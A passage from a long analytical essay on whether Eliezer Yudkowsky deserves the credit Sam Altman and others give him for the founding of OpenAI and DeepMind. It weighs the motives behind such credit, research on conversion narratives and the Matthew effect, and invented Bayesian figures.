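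Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's promise of openness was one of the worst ideas in the project. He reasoned that if nobody knows how to control a powerful AI, giving everyone copies only increases the number of people who can lose control of one. His side of the argument reached the founders within weeks. In early January 2016 somebody forwarded them an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a well-known writer from the LessWrong community, asking whether AI should be open. Sutskever summarised the concern in an email to Musk and others. If AI improved very suddenly, and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help some unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe one. He partly agreed, saying that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Yudkowsky had argued for the sudden jump in his debate with Robin Hanson,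 but in this email it appears as an objection to OpenAI's promise of openness, not as a reason for having founded OpenAI.

### How the ideas could have reached the founders

The most likely route of influence runs from Yudkowsky through Bostrom to both Altman and Musk. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, six months before Altman did, and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Both men praised the book in the year before they started OpenAI, and Bostrom acknowledged his debts to Yudkowsky.

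Yudkowsky may also have had a more direct influence through Musk. A Bloomberg newsletter of March 2023, reposted as *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), reports that he "helped convince Musk to take the risk seriously", but gives no details. Metz and colleagues instead credit Hassabis, for what he said over lunch at SpaceX. Both accounts could be right, since people often need to hear an alarming idea more than once before they act on it.

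Altman's list also suggests an indirect way Yudkowsky may have contributed to OpenAI's founding. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Altman proposed OpenAI in 2015 so that someone other than Google would reach AGI first. If Yudkowsky helped DeepMind survive its first year, he helped create the rival that made OpenAI seem necessary. He would have contributed in this way without persuading anyone, even if Altman had never read his work. However, this explanation involves many steps, and most of them were other people's decisions.

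The records support a weaker version of Altman's claim. Yudkowsky's arguments were an important source of the fear that led to OpenAI, and Altman had recently consulted the head of Yudkowsky's institute. But no well-known document from 2014 or 2015 shows Altman naming Yudkowsky as a reason for starting the company. The blog posts recommend Bostrom, and the reason to act given in the emails is Google.

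### Thanks, a taunt or an argument

Some people who wrote about the post in 2023 doubted that Altman meant it kindly. Smoking Robot wrote that Altman had credited Yudkowsky with something Yudkowsky seemed to want nothing to do with. The Bloomberg newsletter said the post seemed like "rubbing salt in a wound" and suggested that Altman might have been trolling. That suspicion was reasonable, given that Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created, because he thought humanity had chosen not to rise above its usual behaviour. Even if it were true that he had done more than anyone to bring AGI closer, telling him so would be unkind, and saying it as a joke would be cruel.

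Altman makes jokes with a straight face. At a conference in 2015, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Capital Brief said the line was ill-advised if he was joking. Listeners had to decide how seriously to take it, as they do with his remark about the Nobel Peace Prize.

The evidence that Altman meant the remark as thanks is stronger. He seems to have placed Yudkowsky among his heroes, at least in banter, two months before it, and he posed with him three weeks after it. Between those two events, he sent a draft of an important OpenAI essay to Nate Soares, who was running MIRI, and Soares published his largely critical comments. People who only want to taunt an opponent don't usually ask his closest colleague to review their work. Altman also gave specific examples, each with some basis in fact.

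The second half of the follow-up offers another explanation, that Altman thought speeding up AGI was good. The essay he had shown to Soares, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, came out on 24 February and made the same case. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two outsiders, tries to reconstruct the strongest version of that case.

Their reconstruction begins with the claim that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, because it gives governments time to respond and lets researchers use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. The next claim is that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes soon. Only a few companies were then at the frontier, all Western and most openly worried about the risk, so they had a better chance of agreeing to slow down than a larger, more varied group would have later. There was also less "compute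 overhang", meaning existing computing power that nobody has yet used to train AI. If developers wait while chips accumulate, whoever resumes can make a sudden large advance.

The last step is that time is worth more once very capable systems exist. Safety researchers learn more from a month of working with such systems than from a month of imagining them, and governments tend to regulate things that exist. So it can be worth giving up several months now for fewer but better months later. The two writers said they did not fully accept the case themselves, and they conceded that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safest, if anyone could bring that about.

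A reader objected in the comments that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can choose only whether to accelerate. As an illustration, the reader supposed that if takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, as Yudkowsky describes, humanity might have a 1 per cent chance of surviving if companies held back and none if they accelerated. If instead overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration might raise the chance from 5 per cent to 50. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without it.

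These figures were only an illustration, but they help explain how Altman could see the acceleration as worthy of a Nobel Prize while Yudkowsky saw it as a catastrophe. On these figures, accelerating is the better choice unless the chance that we live in the gentler world is below about 2 per cent. Yudkowsky, who according to TIME put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 99 per cent, may well be that sure that we don't. The figures also assume most of what is in dispute, since almost all the benefit comes from the guess that acceleration would make survival ten times as likely in the gentler world.

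If Altman believed something like this, his first sentence was praise by his own standards. It would still be an odd way to thank Yudkowsky, because Altman knew Yudkowsky did not share those standards.

Other people read the post as an argument against warnings, since saying that a technology could destroy the world implies that it would be extremely powerful. That idea was already circulating in 2021. In an interview that year, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, said that the writer Michael Nielsen considered the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI, and thought the concern had accelerated progress overall. Berger did not say whether he agreed.

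Altman's remark fits this argument, but he wrote only that Yudkowsky got people interested in AGI, not whether the warnings did so. In his first essays, Yudkowsky urged readers to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, and his institute still planned to build an AGI when DeepMind's founders came to its Summit. Some of the interest Altman had in mind could have come from that earlier enthusiasm. Altman's own blog suggests that he was first attracted to AI and then became frightened of it within a year, shortly before OpenAI was founded.

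The most plausible reading is that Altman meant what he wrote and knew that Yudkowsky would hate it. He had reasons to admire Yudkowsky, had a theory under which accelerating AI was good, and had recently quarreled with him, so the post makes sense as both a compliment and a dig.

### Yudkowsky's reply, and what Altman said later

Bloomberg asked both men about the remark. Altman declined to comment. Yudkowsky said he could not know whether Altman was trolling him, and in that answer he neither accepted nor denied having accelerated AGI.

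Yudkowsky's earlier remarks show more about how he saw OpenAI's founding. In 2021 he blamed Musk for OpenAI, and especially for turning the danger into a contest over ownership. He did not describe the company as a consequence of his own work gone wrong. He may have found that thought unbearable, or he may have judged that people who heard his warning and did the opposite were responsible for their own decision.

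Altman spoke about Yudkowsky at more length in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He agreed that there was some chance of AI killing everyone and said it was important to acknowledge it. When Fridman asked about the case for expecting disaster, Altman recommended a blog post by Yudkowsky on why alignment is so hard, which he thought was well reasoned although he disagreed with a lot of it. In 2015, when OpenAI was starting, he had sent readers interested in AI risk to Bostrom instead.

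The disagreement was about method. Altman said the only way he knew to solve such a problem was "iterating our way through it, learning early", and limiting the number of situations in which people had only one chance to get things right. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, a commentary on the interview, gives Altman a lot of credit for taking the warnings seriously, "at least verbally", but objects that limiting such situations does not help enough unless there are none. Yudkowsky has always worried that there will be at least one, when a system first becomes able to overpower its makers.

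In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and hundreds of other researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman also credited other people for OpenAI's beginnings. He said on a podcast that September that Musk had helped to attract talented people to the company (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI*). Musk provided money, recruits and publicity, and the emails show that he agreed to the plan. His contribution to the founding is much easier to document than Yudkowsky's.

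On 12 September 2026 Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow the development of advanced AI, and proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. This is consistent with his 2023 argument that the world should reach AGI early and then move slowly through the dangerous part, though it may look like a reversal for someone who had once suggested a peace prize for speeding things up. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether the companies should have stopped before building such systems at all.

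### How the post got shorter

The Bloomberg newsletter quoted Altman as tweeting that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The quotation starts just after "IMO", so Altman's opinion reads like a finding. The newsletter also left out the tweet's second sentence, which gave DeepMind's funding and the founding of OpenAI as examples, so its readers had nothing they could check.

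Bloomberg also quoted only part of the follow-up, including the words about deserving the Nobel Peace Prize but leaving out the remark about short timelines and slow takeoff. That remark was Altman's reason for thinking that acceleration might make the world safer. Without it, the mention of the prize sounds purely sarcastic, and the newsletter's suggestion that he was trolling is much easier to believe.

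NewsBusters, an American conservative site that criticises the press, then copied both of Bloomberg's shortened quotations in an article accusing Bloomberg of belittling the dangers of AI. It also repeated the suggestion about trolling, but dropped the sentence in which Yudkowsky said he could not know and Altman declined to comment. After these two retellings, Altman's post, which had contained a hedge, three examples and a theory, read as a boast or an insult.

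Alton's article in the *Spectator* kept Altman's phrase "critical in the decision", which Bloomberg had dropped, and in the same sentence presented the introduction of DeepMind's founders to their first funder as a separate fact. This tells readers more about what Yudkowsky is supposed to have done. But Altman had used both points to support a larger claim, which he labelled as his opinion, that Yudkowsky had accelerated AGI more than anyone else. Alton's sentence makes the two points look like independent evidence of Yudkowsky's importance, although Altman made both claims in the same post and had been present for only one of the events.

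## Why donors and executives give this credit

Altman may have wanted to thank Yudkowsky, annoy him, or both, and Tallinn and Thiel also had mixed reasons for speaking. Seven motives could plausibly explain public credit for Yudkowsky, and each would tend to produce a different kind of statement.

| Motive | What a speaker with this motive would tend to do |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | Name a particular lesson or favour, and keep naming it when there is nothing to gain |
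| Explaining an unusual use of money | Stress how good the arguments were and how carefully the donor checked them |
| Recruiting others to the cause | Start from doubts the listener shares and describe a path the listener could follow |
| Appearing early and independent | Give early dates, stress how unpopular the idea was, and say little about teachers |
| Sharing out responsibility | Point to other people who caused the danger, especially when under attack |
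| Embarrassing a critic | Credit the critic in public with the very thing the critic opposes |
| Distancing oneself from a former ally | Say that the ally changed, and play down the speaker's own part |

A statement made from any of these motives can still be true. Someone who wants to recruit people will happily tell a true story if there is one. It is more useful to compare how likely the speaker would be to say something if it were true with how likely they would be to say it if it were false.

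Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a donor looking for recruits would tell a conversion story 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 45 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing the story doubles the odds that it is true, so a listener who first thought it 50 per cent likely should move to about 67 per cent. Now suppose a speaker would make an embarrassing admission 20 per cent of the time if it were true and 2 per cent of the time if it were false. Hearing the admission multiplies the odds by ten, which would move the same listener from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

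### Gratitude

Tallinn's credit looks the most like gratitude, because he named a particular benefit to himself and had no obvious need to mention it. In 2026, seventeen years after meeting Yudkowsky, he told Manifold that Yudkowsky had brought him into the subject. By then he had long been worried about other dangers as well.

Altman's post is vaguer. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, but did not say what he himself had learned. He was more specific about Elon Musk. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (2023) reports that in May of that year Altman credited Musk with teaching him the importance of investing in "deep tech", meaning companies built on difficult science or engineering. Musk had criticised Altman in February, according to Smoking Robot. So Altman does sometimes give sincere credit to people who attack him, which makes the charitable reading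 of his post about Yudkowsky easier to believe.

### Explaining the money

Tallinn and Thiel both had unusual donations to explain. Thiel told Bailey in 2007 that no market would pay for the institute's work, which is a good answer to anyone who wonders why an investor is giving money away. Tallinn's account of looking for bugs in the institute's arguments is another. Altman had no donation to justify, so this motive can't explain his post.

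A donor may also want people to know about a gift. In *What do donations buy?*, Harbaugh (1998) distinguished the private "warm glow" of giving from the prestige a donor gains when a charity makes the gift public. He obtained records from a law school that had switched from publishing every gift to listing alumni donors in categories, each with a minimum amount. For the 15 most common amounts, he compared gifts in the year before the change with gifts two years after it. The share of donors giving exactly that amount rose for every amount that had become a category minimum and fell for all but one of the others.

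His model explains why. Without publicity, donors give until they would enjoy spending another dollar on themselves as much as giving it away. If the charity publishes exact amounts, each dollar given also buys some prestige, so they give more. If it publishes categories, donors who would have stopped just below a category's minimum have a reason to reach it.

Harbaugh's evidence is good for alumni of a prestigious school, but it applies only partly to Yudkowsky's donors. MIRI's public list gives exact totals, so there are no category minimums at which gifts could bunch. Harbaugh also assumes that a larger published gift always brings more prestige, but in 2009 a gift to the Singularity Institute might have impressed a few hundred people who followed its work and puzzled everyone else. He notes some evidence that people exaggerate their gifts when surveyed, perhaps by 10 to 100 per cent,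 though he warns that the comparison with charities' records depends on many assumptions. *Popular Science*, by contrast, reports that Tallinn's first cheque was for only $5,000, a detail that a donor seeking prestige would not be keen to publicise.

Tallinn could still have repeated the story later partly for prestige. Once presidents and chief executives were discussing the dangers of AI, it was flattering to have funded work on the subject when hardly anyone else would.

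### Stories that win people over

Tallinn has openly tried to persuade others since he accepted Yudkowsky's arguments, so he may have come to tell his own story in a way that helps him do it. Sociologists of religion have studied how this happens.

In *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), Snow and Machalek examined how converts talk. Snow had spent a year and a half as a participant observer in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members chanted and recruited in public places. He went to its meetings about three nights a week. He and Machalek compared what members said with testimony from other movements, including the writer Arthur Koestler's account of becoming a communist.

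Snow and Machalek found that converts rebuild their life stories around the conversion. A married couple who had thought themselves happy, for example, now said that illusions had hidden their true selves from each other. Some converts exaggerated or even invented events to fit what they now believed, but Snow and Machalek did not think they meant to deceive anyone. Everyone's memories change as new experiences give old ones a different meaning, but conversion changes them much more. Snow and Machalek concluded that converts are unreliable sources on why they converted, whether to a religion, a political cause, an occupation or a kind of psychotherapy.

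A convert's group also influences how they tell the story of their conversion. James Beckford showed this in 1978 with accounts by Jehovah's Witnesses, whose governing organisation is the Watchtower Society. According to McKinnon's summary in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, Witnesses make the Society the main character and describe a slow, measured recognition of the truth. Members of some other movements describe a sudden flash of insight. Warburg, in *Theorising conversion*, calls Beckford's conclusion a much needed warning against trusting converts' accounts uncritically. She adds that researchers usually have to rely on later recollections, because hardly anyone documents a conversion while it is happening.

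McKinnon says conversion stories serve three purposes. They show that the teller is a competent member of the group, help the teller keep up a new identity, and invite outsiders to have the same experience. Tallinn's story suits the third purpose, recruitment, well. He begins as a practical programmer who has never heard of the problem, and he describes the institute's staff as "weird people", as a sceptical listener might. He then reads, checks the reasoning and fails to find a mistake, as any listener could. The story would also please readers of LessWrong, who admire people for changing their minds after careful thought.

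Tallinn's account of first reading Yudkowsky has probably become tidier with retelling. McKinnon observes that stories often lose stray details as people retell them. That would explain the joke about Yudkowsky writing faster than Tallinn could read, and perhaps why Tallinn's dates for his first reading differ by up to two years.

But McKinnon also argues that a well-shaped story can still describe real events. People choose and arrange events to suit the ending. Someone would pick different events from their life for a job application than for a divorce petition, and could be truthful in both.

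Tallinn differs from the converts in these studies in three ways. First, according to the research McKinnon reviews, most converts already have a relationship with somebody in the group when they hear its message, but Tallinn read alone for months before he met anyone. Second, Snow and Machalek found that converts come to explain everything by a single cause, as Koestler did when he felt he had "an answer to every question". Tallinn has instead come to divide his worry among several possible disasters. Third, he left documents from years before he told the story to *Edge*. His first email to Yudkowsky and his 2011 exchange with Karnofsky show him accepting the main argument and working with it.

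The research therefore gives good reason to distrust the neat details of Tallinn's story, such as when he found the essays and which one came first, but much less reason to doubt that Yudkowsky persuaded him.

### Being early, and being well known

A speaker who wants to look like an early and independent thinker has a reason to leave Yudkowsky out. Hassabis's story about winning over Thiel fits this motive, since it describes a year of preparation and a clever conversation about chess but doesn't mention an introduction. It is also the kind of story an interviewer would hope to hear. Altman's remark that AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" when DeepMind raised money flatters everyone who took AGI seriously then, but he gives the credit for that to Yudkowsky.

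Tallinn's accounts don't fit the motive well. An early date would suit him, but the earliest one comes from *Popular Science*, and in his own first account Tallinn gave the latest. He has also said plainly that he took the argument from Yudkowsky, though he says he looked for errors himself.

Yudkowsky's fame can also affect how much credit he gets, whatever the speaker's motive. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how credit accumulates for people who are already well known. He drew mainly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, and also on scientists' letters, diaries, notebooks and biographies.

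The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little. This happened mostly when people of unequal reputation wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. When one physicist was unknown, a famous colleague got the credit for something the physicist had also worked out. Once he was famous himself, people credited him with ideas that others had thought of first. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more.

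Yudkowsky is the best-known member of a small group that worked together, so he can easily get credit for what others did. Tallinn credited the institute in 2011, when Karnofsky had asked him about it, and Yudkowsky in later interviews. Karnofsky's question explains part of the difference, but Merton would also predict the change. Altman likewise named only Yudkowsky for helping to get DeepMind funded, although a whole organisation ran the Summit and Luke Nosek persuaded Founders Fund to invest.

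The effect can also work against Yudkowsky. In 2015, Altman chose to recommend a book on AI risk by Bostrom, an Oxford professor, which contained some of Yudkowsky's ideas.

Merton thought the pattern was unfair to individuals but could help science, because a famous name draws attention to work that people would otherwise miss. He cited a finding that any one chemist reads only about 0.5 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. Tallinn similarly used his reputation to draw attention to Yudkowsky's arguments, and won over Huw Price.

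Merton's evidence is limited because he relied on the laureates' opinions about who deserved credit and did not measure what each person had contributed. Scientists also put their names on papers, but no one's name is attached to an introduction at a party or a conversation that changes someone's mind, so it is even easier for the wrong person to get the credit.

### Responsibility and embarrassment

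Altman may have posted for less generous reasons, either to share the blame for a dangerous technology or to embarrass Yudkowsky, who was blaming him.

Altman had worried about his own part for years. NZ Herald (2023) reports that over dinner in 2019 he compared OpenAI's ambition to the Manhattan Project's. He said AGI could bring great prosperity but might also destroy the world, and asked, "Am I doing something good? Or really bad?" *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023), published eight days before his post about Yudkowsky, reported a similar mixture of hope and fear. In the post, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than "anyone else", including Altman himself, to bring AGI closer. A person with these doubts might find it comforting that his fiercest critic had done more than he had.

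People who want to share blame usually accept that there is something to be blamed for. In December 2022, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, Altman tweeted that the benefits of AGI could be so amazing that it was "well worth overcoming the great challenges to get there". He also suggested that accelerating AGI might one day earn Yudkowsky a Nobel Peace Prize. If he meant that, he was offering Yudkowsky a share of an honour, so a wish to share blame would explain the credit only if he was joking about the prize.

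The wish to embarrass Yudkowsky explains more of the wording. Altman said publicly, in the strongest terms he could, that Yudkowsky had done the most to bring about the outcome Yudkowsky feared most. That wish alone does less to explain why Altman gave fairly accurate examples.

Altman may have been both complimenting and rebuking Yudkowsky, as he did with Musk in January 2025. Musk had publicly doubted whether the money for a newly announced project would appear. According to Fortune (2025), Altman called him "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time", but also wrote that he hoped Musk would mostly put the country ahead of his own companies. Altman had meanwhile told OpenAI's employees to "simply ignore" Musk's comments.

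Both the suspicious and the charitable readings of Altman's post can become impossible to disprove. Smoking Robot interpreted Altman's selfie with Yudkowsky and Grimes as firing back at Yudkowsky and taking a swipe at Musk. If even a friendly photograph counts as an attack, nothing Altman did could count against the suspicious reading. A charitable reader who excuses every jab as affectionate teasing makes the same mistake. The evidence rules out pure mockery and pure gratitude, but it doesn't show how much of each Altman felt.

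### Former allies

In his recent statements, Thiel may be trying to distance himself from a former ally. He says the institute lost its ambition and plays down his own part in it, although he once supplied much of its income and helped start its Summit.

According to McKinnon, people who leave a religion tell a different story from the one they told as members, because the story now has to end with their departure. That alone doesn't make the new story more or less true. Thiel never described himself as a convert of Yudkowsky's, but his story has changed in this way. In 2007 he described the institute as a group of clever people working on an important problem. By 2022 he remembered its early years mainly as the start of a decline.

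Gizmodo suggests that Thiel's idea of evil is self-serving, because anyone who fits it will also threaten his business interests. He invests in technology, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop some of it. But Thiel was arguing against worldwide bans in 2007, while he was still funding the institute. He seems to hold the view sincerely, though his interests may explain why he argues for it so loudly.

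Altman said in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023) that disagreements get more contentious the closer people are to wanting the same thing, and that "You see this in sects and religious orders." He was talking about the leaders of AI companies, but the description fits Thiel and Yudkowsky, who both once hoped the institute would build a friendly superintelligence. Their quarrel also suggests some caution about Thiel's harshest claims, since people tend to exaggerate the influence of a friend they have fallen out with.

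### What the credit cost

Merton pointed out that the laureates who described unfair credit had benefited from it, whereas complaints from its victims might have been suspect. The laureates had little reason to make it up.

Tallinn's early support passes a similar test, because as a founder of Skype he risked looking foolish when he vouched for the institute in 2011. It had few impressive supporters then, and Karnofsky had told its staff that this counted against it. In 2018 Tallinn told the conference in San Francisco that people could now discuss AI safety in public without being ostracised, so he evidently remembered a time when they could not.

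Tallinn wanted to make the arguments respectable, and crediting Yudkowsky, a blogger with no degree, may also have made that harder. If he had been inventing a conversion to impress outsiders, he would have done better to credit Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher he knew. Yet he was already sending Karnofsky one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2011, and he still credits Yudkowsky now.

Tallinn did not risk much by giving this credit, since he was rich and his reputation from Skype was secure. One of Merton's laureates said he could be generous with credit because people would credit him with a whole paper even if his name came last. The researcher who would work on safety at DeepMind only part-time, for fear of harming his career, had more to lose. Tallinn also gained some standing among the institute's supporters, who were glad to mention his name. His willingness to look odd is good evidence that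 he was sincere, but a sincere person can still misremember a date or accept a bad argument.

By 2026 he risked almost nothing by telling the same story, because his early support had come to look far-sighted. What he said and did between 2009 and 2011 is therefore stronger evidence than the later interviews, which add detail but little proof.

It is harder to tell whether Altman gave anything up by writing his post. If he thought accelerating AGI was a great achievement, he was being generous in giving someone else most of the credit, but if he thought his readers would see it as a disgrace, he was shifting the blame to an opponent. The test can't be used to tell which reading is right, because that depends on what Altman valued and whom he expected to read the post. He does seem to have made one real concession, since he headed a company that had just become famous and gave some credit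 for its founding to a man who wished it did not exist. But he gave up little, because no one was going to take OpenAI away from him either.

Altman took a greater risk the following month, when he recommended Yudkowsky's essay on alignment in his interview with Lex Fridman, because he was sending a large audience to a strong argument against what his own company was doing. He would have had little reason to do that if he only wanted to make Yudkowsky look ridiculous.

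## What the statements can show about influence

A speaker can be sincere and right about what changed their mind but wrong about what that change led to. In The TED AI Show's *The magic intelligence in the sky* (2025), an episode of a Vox series on fears about AI, host Julia Longoria describes the possibility of an AI apocalypse as the most influential idea of the community around LessWrong. She says the idea influenced Elon Musk and "created an entire industry".

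For Musk's worry to show that Yudkowsky influenced the AI industry, three more things must be true. Musk must have been unlikely to reach the same view without Yudkowsky's circle. He must have acted because of that view rather than for other reasons, such as wanting to keep up with Google. And his actions must have made a difference that nobody else would have made. Musk can vouch for his own reasons, but not for what others would have done without him.

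### Where the inference can fail

An idea that someone got from Yudkowsky might have reached them anyway. On the 2011 call that Karnofsky and Tallinn wrote up, Tallinn supported his case with a line from Nick Bostrom, "when smart, smarter is more dangerous". So within about two years of meeting Yudkowsky, Tallinn was also drawing on someone else who might have persuaded him. If he had never found the blog and had instead read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, he would have started donating and giving talks about five years later, and Yudkowsky's influence on him would amount to what he did in those five years. That is still a good deal, since hardly anyone else was giving then. This comparison is too simple, though, because Bostrom took some of his ideas from Yudkowsky and might have written a different book without him.

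Several causes may each have been enough to produce a decision. If Bostrom's book and Google's purchase of DeepMind would each have led Altman to propose OpenAI, he would still have proposed it if only one of them had happened. The counterfactual influence of each, measured by removing one cause at a time, is then zero, even though something clearly led him to propose it.

When every cause was necessary, the shares of credit instead add up to far more than the whole. Legg took Hassabis to the Summit, Yudkowsky apparently introduced him to Thiel, and Luke Nosek pressed Founders Fund to invest. If all three were necessary to the deal, each man can truthfully say that it would not have happened without him. Yudkowsky could therefore have been "critical" to a decision without having done more than anyone else to bring it about.

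People who read Yudkowsky and were unaffected rarely give interviews about it. Longoria did some of her reporting at a gathering of LessWrong readers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people told her how his fan fiction or his blog had drawn them in. Readers who had not been drawn in had little reason to attend. *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, estimates that about 20 million more people had visited the site since 2017. Very few of them can have changed careers or given money because of what they read.

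Readers who have not publicly credited Yudkowsky are relevant to how persuasive he is in general, but they are not evidence that he failed to persuade Tallinn. Even if he persuaded only one reader in a hundred thousand, the effect could be large if that reader was a founder of Skype.

Witnesses may also rely on one another for information, as Altman does for what he knows about DeepMind's funding. Longoria's remark about Musk adds evidence to Bloomberg's report from two years earlier only if she learned it from a different source.

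### Two statements in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much these problems matter. Altman claimed in a post that Yudkowsky has done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Suppose that before seeing the post, a reader thought this claim had a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is generous given how many people have worked on AI. Suppose also that there was a 20 per cent chance Altman would post it if it were true, and a 10 per cent chance if it were false.

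In 1,000 imaginary cases, the claim is true in 100, and Altman posts it in 20 of those. It is false in the other 900, and he posts it in 90 of those. He is therefore right in 20 of the 110 cases where he posts it, so his post should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent.

Tallinn makes a narrower claim, that Yudkowsky persuaded him. Suppose a listener initially thinks this claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that Tallinn would make it with a probability of 80 per cent if it were true and 5 per cent if it were false. In 1,000 such cases, Tallinn would make the claim 425 times, and it would be true in 400 of them. After hearing it, the listener should think the claim is about 94 per cent likely to be true.

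The different starting points explain only part of the gap. If the reader had also started at 50 per cent on Altman's claim, the post would have brought them to 67 per cent, still far below 94. The rest of the gap comes from how likely each man would be to say the same thing if it were false. The 0.1 for Altman covers teasing, flattery and the chance that he sincerely believes the claim but is wrong. A sincere speaker is much more likely to be wrong about a whole field of research than about his own change of mind.

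Tallinn has credited Yudkowsky or the institute at least five times between 2011 and 2026. In the example, he is 16 times as likely to give his account if it is true as if it is false. Multiplying by 16 for each telling would give more than a million to one in favour of his account, which is absurd because the tellings all rely on one man's memory.

The multiplication is wrong because the tellings are not independent. Once Tallinn has told the story, a second telling is evidence for it only to the extent that he is more likely to repeat a true story than a false one, and people tend to repeat their stories in either case. If he would repeat a true one with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.8, a second telling raises the probability that the story is true from 94.1 per cent to 94.7 per cent. A third adds even less if by then he is mostly remembering the earlier tellings.

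Tallinn's first email to Yudkowsky adds much more than another telling, because he wrote it before the story took shape.

### Leaders who credit someone else

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, heard the institute's case in 2011 and was not persuaded. His doubts are on record because Karnofsky published the notes of the call with Tallinn.

Amodei first questioned whether the institute's work would prove relevant, with so much other AI research going on. He thought a company such as Google or Facebook might soon discover something that changed everyone's idea of what intelligent systems are. Tallinn expected such a discovery to come from neuroscientists, AGI startups or possibly Google. He agreed that it could make the institute's work pointless, but thought the stakes justified the work anyway. Amodei said he understood the argument for being careful, but he doubted the whole framework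 of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI.

Much of this has held up. Amodei's company built the AI systems it sells through machine learning on a very large scale, which is not how the institute pictured a seed AI. But he did not dismiss the danger, and he later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. His interest also had at least one source outside the institute, his conversations with Shane Legg. Arguing against Yudkowsky's ideas may have sharpened his own, but the notes can't show that. Amodei has made no well-known statement crediting Yudkowsky as Tallinn does.

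Yudkowsky's influence on Musk is harder to judge because the explanations of Musk's worry about AI come from other people, who disagree about whether Hassabis or Yudkowsky's circle caused it. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, but that doesn't show that the book changed his mind, and he may have been worried before he read it. If Bostrom did persuade him, Yudkowsky deserves some indirect credit, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky can't both get full credit for it.

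Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has also brought people into the field who don't mention Yudkowsky. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), collects several such histories. In one, somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of the book in his first week at university in 2015. He trained for AI safety work and later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. When the grantmaker asked him what had mattered most, he named personal grants, a training programme and people who were already worried about AI, but not the book. So even when a person's first contact with the field is clear, they may not later think it was decisive.

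A leader's silence about Yudkowsky is stronger evidence against influence when the leader had a reason to mention him. Suppose a leader he influenced would name him in 30 per cent of long interviews, and one he did not influence never would. A listener who initially thinks influence is 50 per cent likely should lower that estimate only to about 41 per cent after hearing no mention. If the interviewer asks directly who shaped the leader's views, and an influenced leader would then name Yudkowsky 80 per cent of the time, silence should lower the estimate to about 17 per cent. Ten silent interviews with the same leader are weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be, because a person who prefers to leave a name out will do so every time.

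Lightcone Infrastructure thinks the hidden influence is large. It claims that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. But it made the claim in an appeal for about $3 million, which gave it a reason to stress the site's importance. LessWrong has also published tens of thousands of posts, most of them not by Yudkowsky, so an idea from the site may not be his.

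### What people in the field say when asked

Surveys partly make up for the shortage of accounts from other people, because they also include those who name somebody else as an influence. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed promising people about what had led them to work on risks to humanity's long-term future, especially from AI and engineered diseases. It says it asked advisers in each field to suggest people they expected to have unusually valuable careers, preferring those who had come to notice since mid-2017. It offered 242 people $200 each to take part, and 217 completed the questionnaire, which took about three hours.

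The opening questions were better than most interviews at identifying causes. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to compare themselves with people of similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates, and to list whatever had made them likely to do more good than those people. Respondents then chose the four items that had mattered most. Later they rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places from a prepared list. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped me a lot" 10, and influences that had hindered the respondent lost points on the same scale.

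Yudkowsky's writing scored well under each of Open Philanthropy's counting methods. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* places it in an unranked top group of seven, with Bostrom's works, the philosopher Peter Singer's works, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, local and university groups for effective altruism, and two other organisations. No single influence got more than 10 per cent of the points. On this evidence, Yudkowsky's writing helped these people about as much as a leading organisation did, and it supplied at most a tenth of the help they reported.

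Open Philanthropy also traced how respondents had first come across these ideas, so Rose had to decide what to credit when a friend recommends *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the reader goes on to spend months on LessWrong. Rose credited the book, reasoning that anyone could have recommended it but no other book could have replaced it. Rose admitted that this distinction might be inconsistent. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky deserves more credit for his writing than for introducing Hassabis to Thiel.

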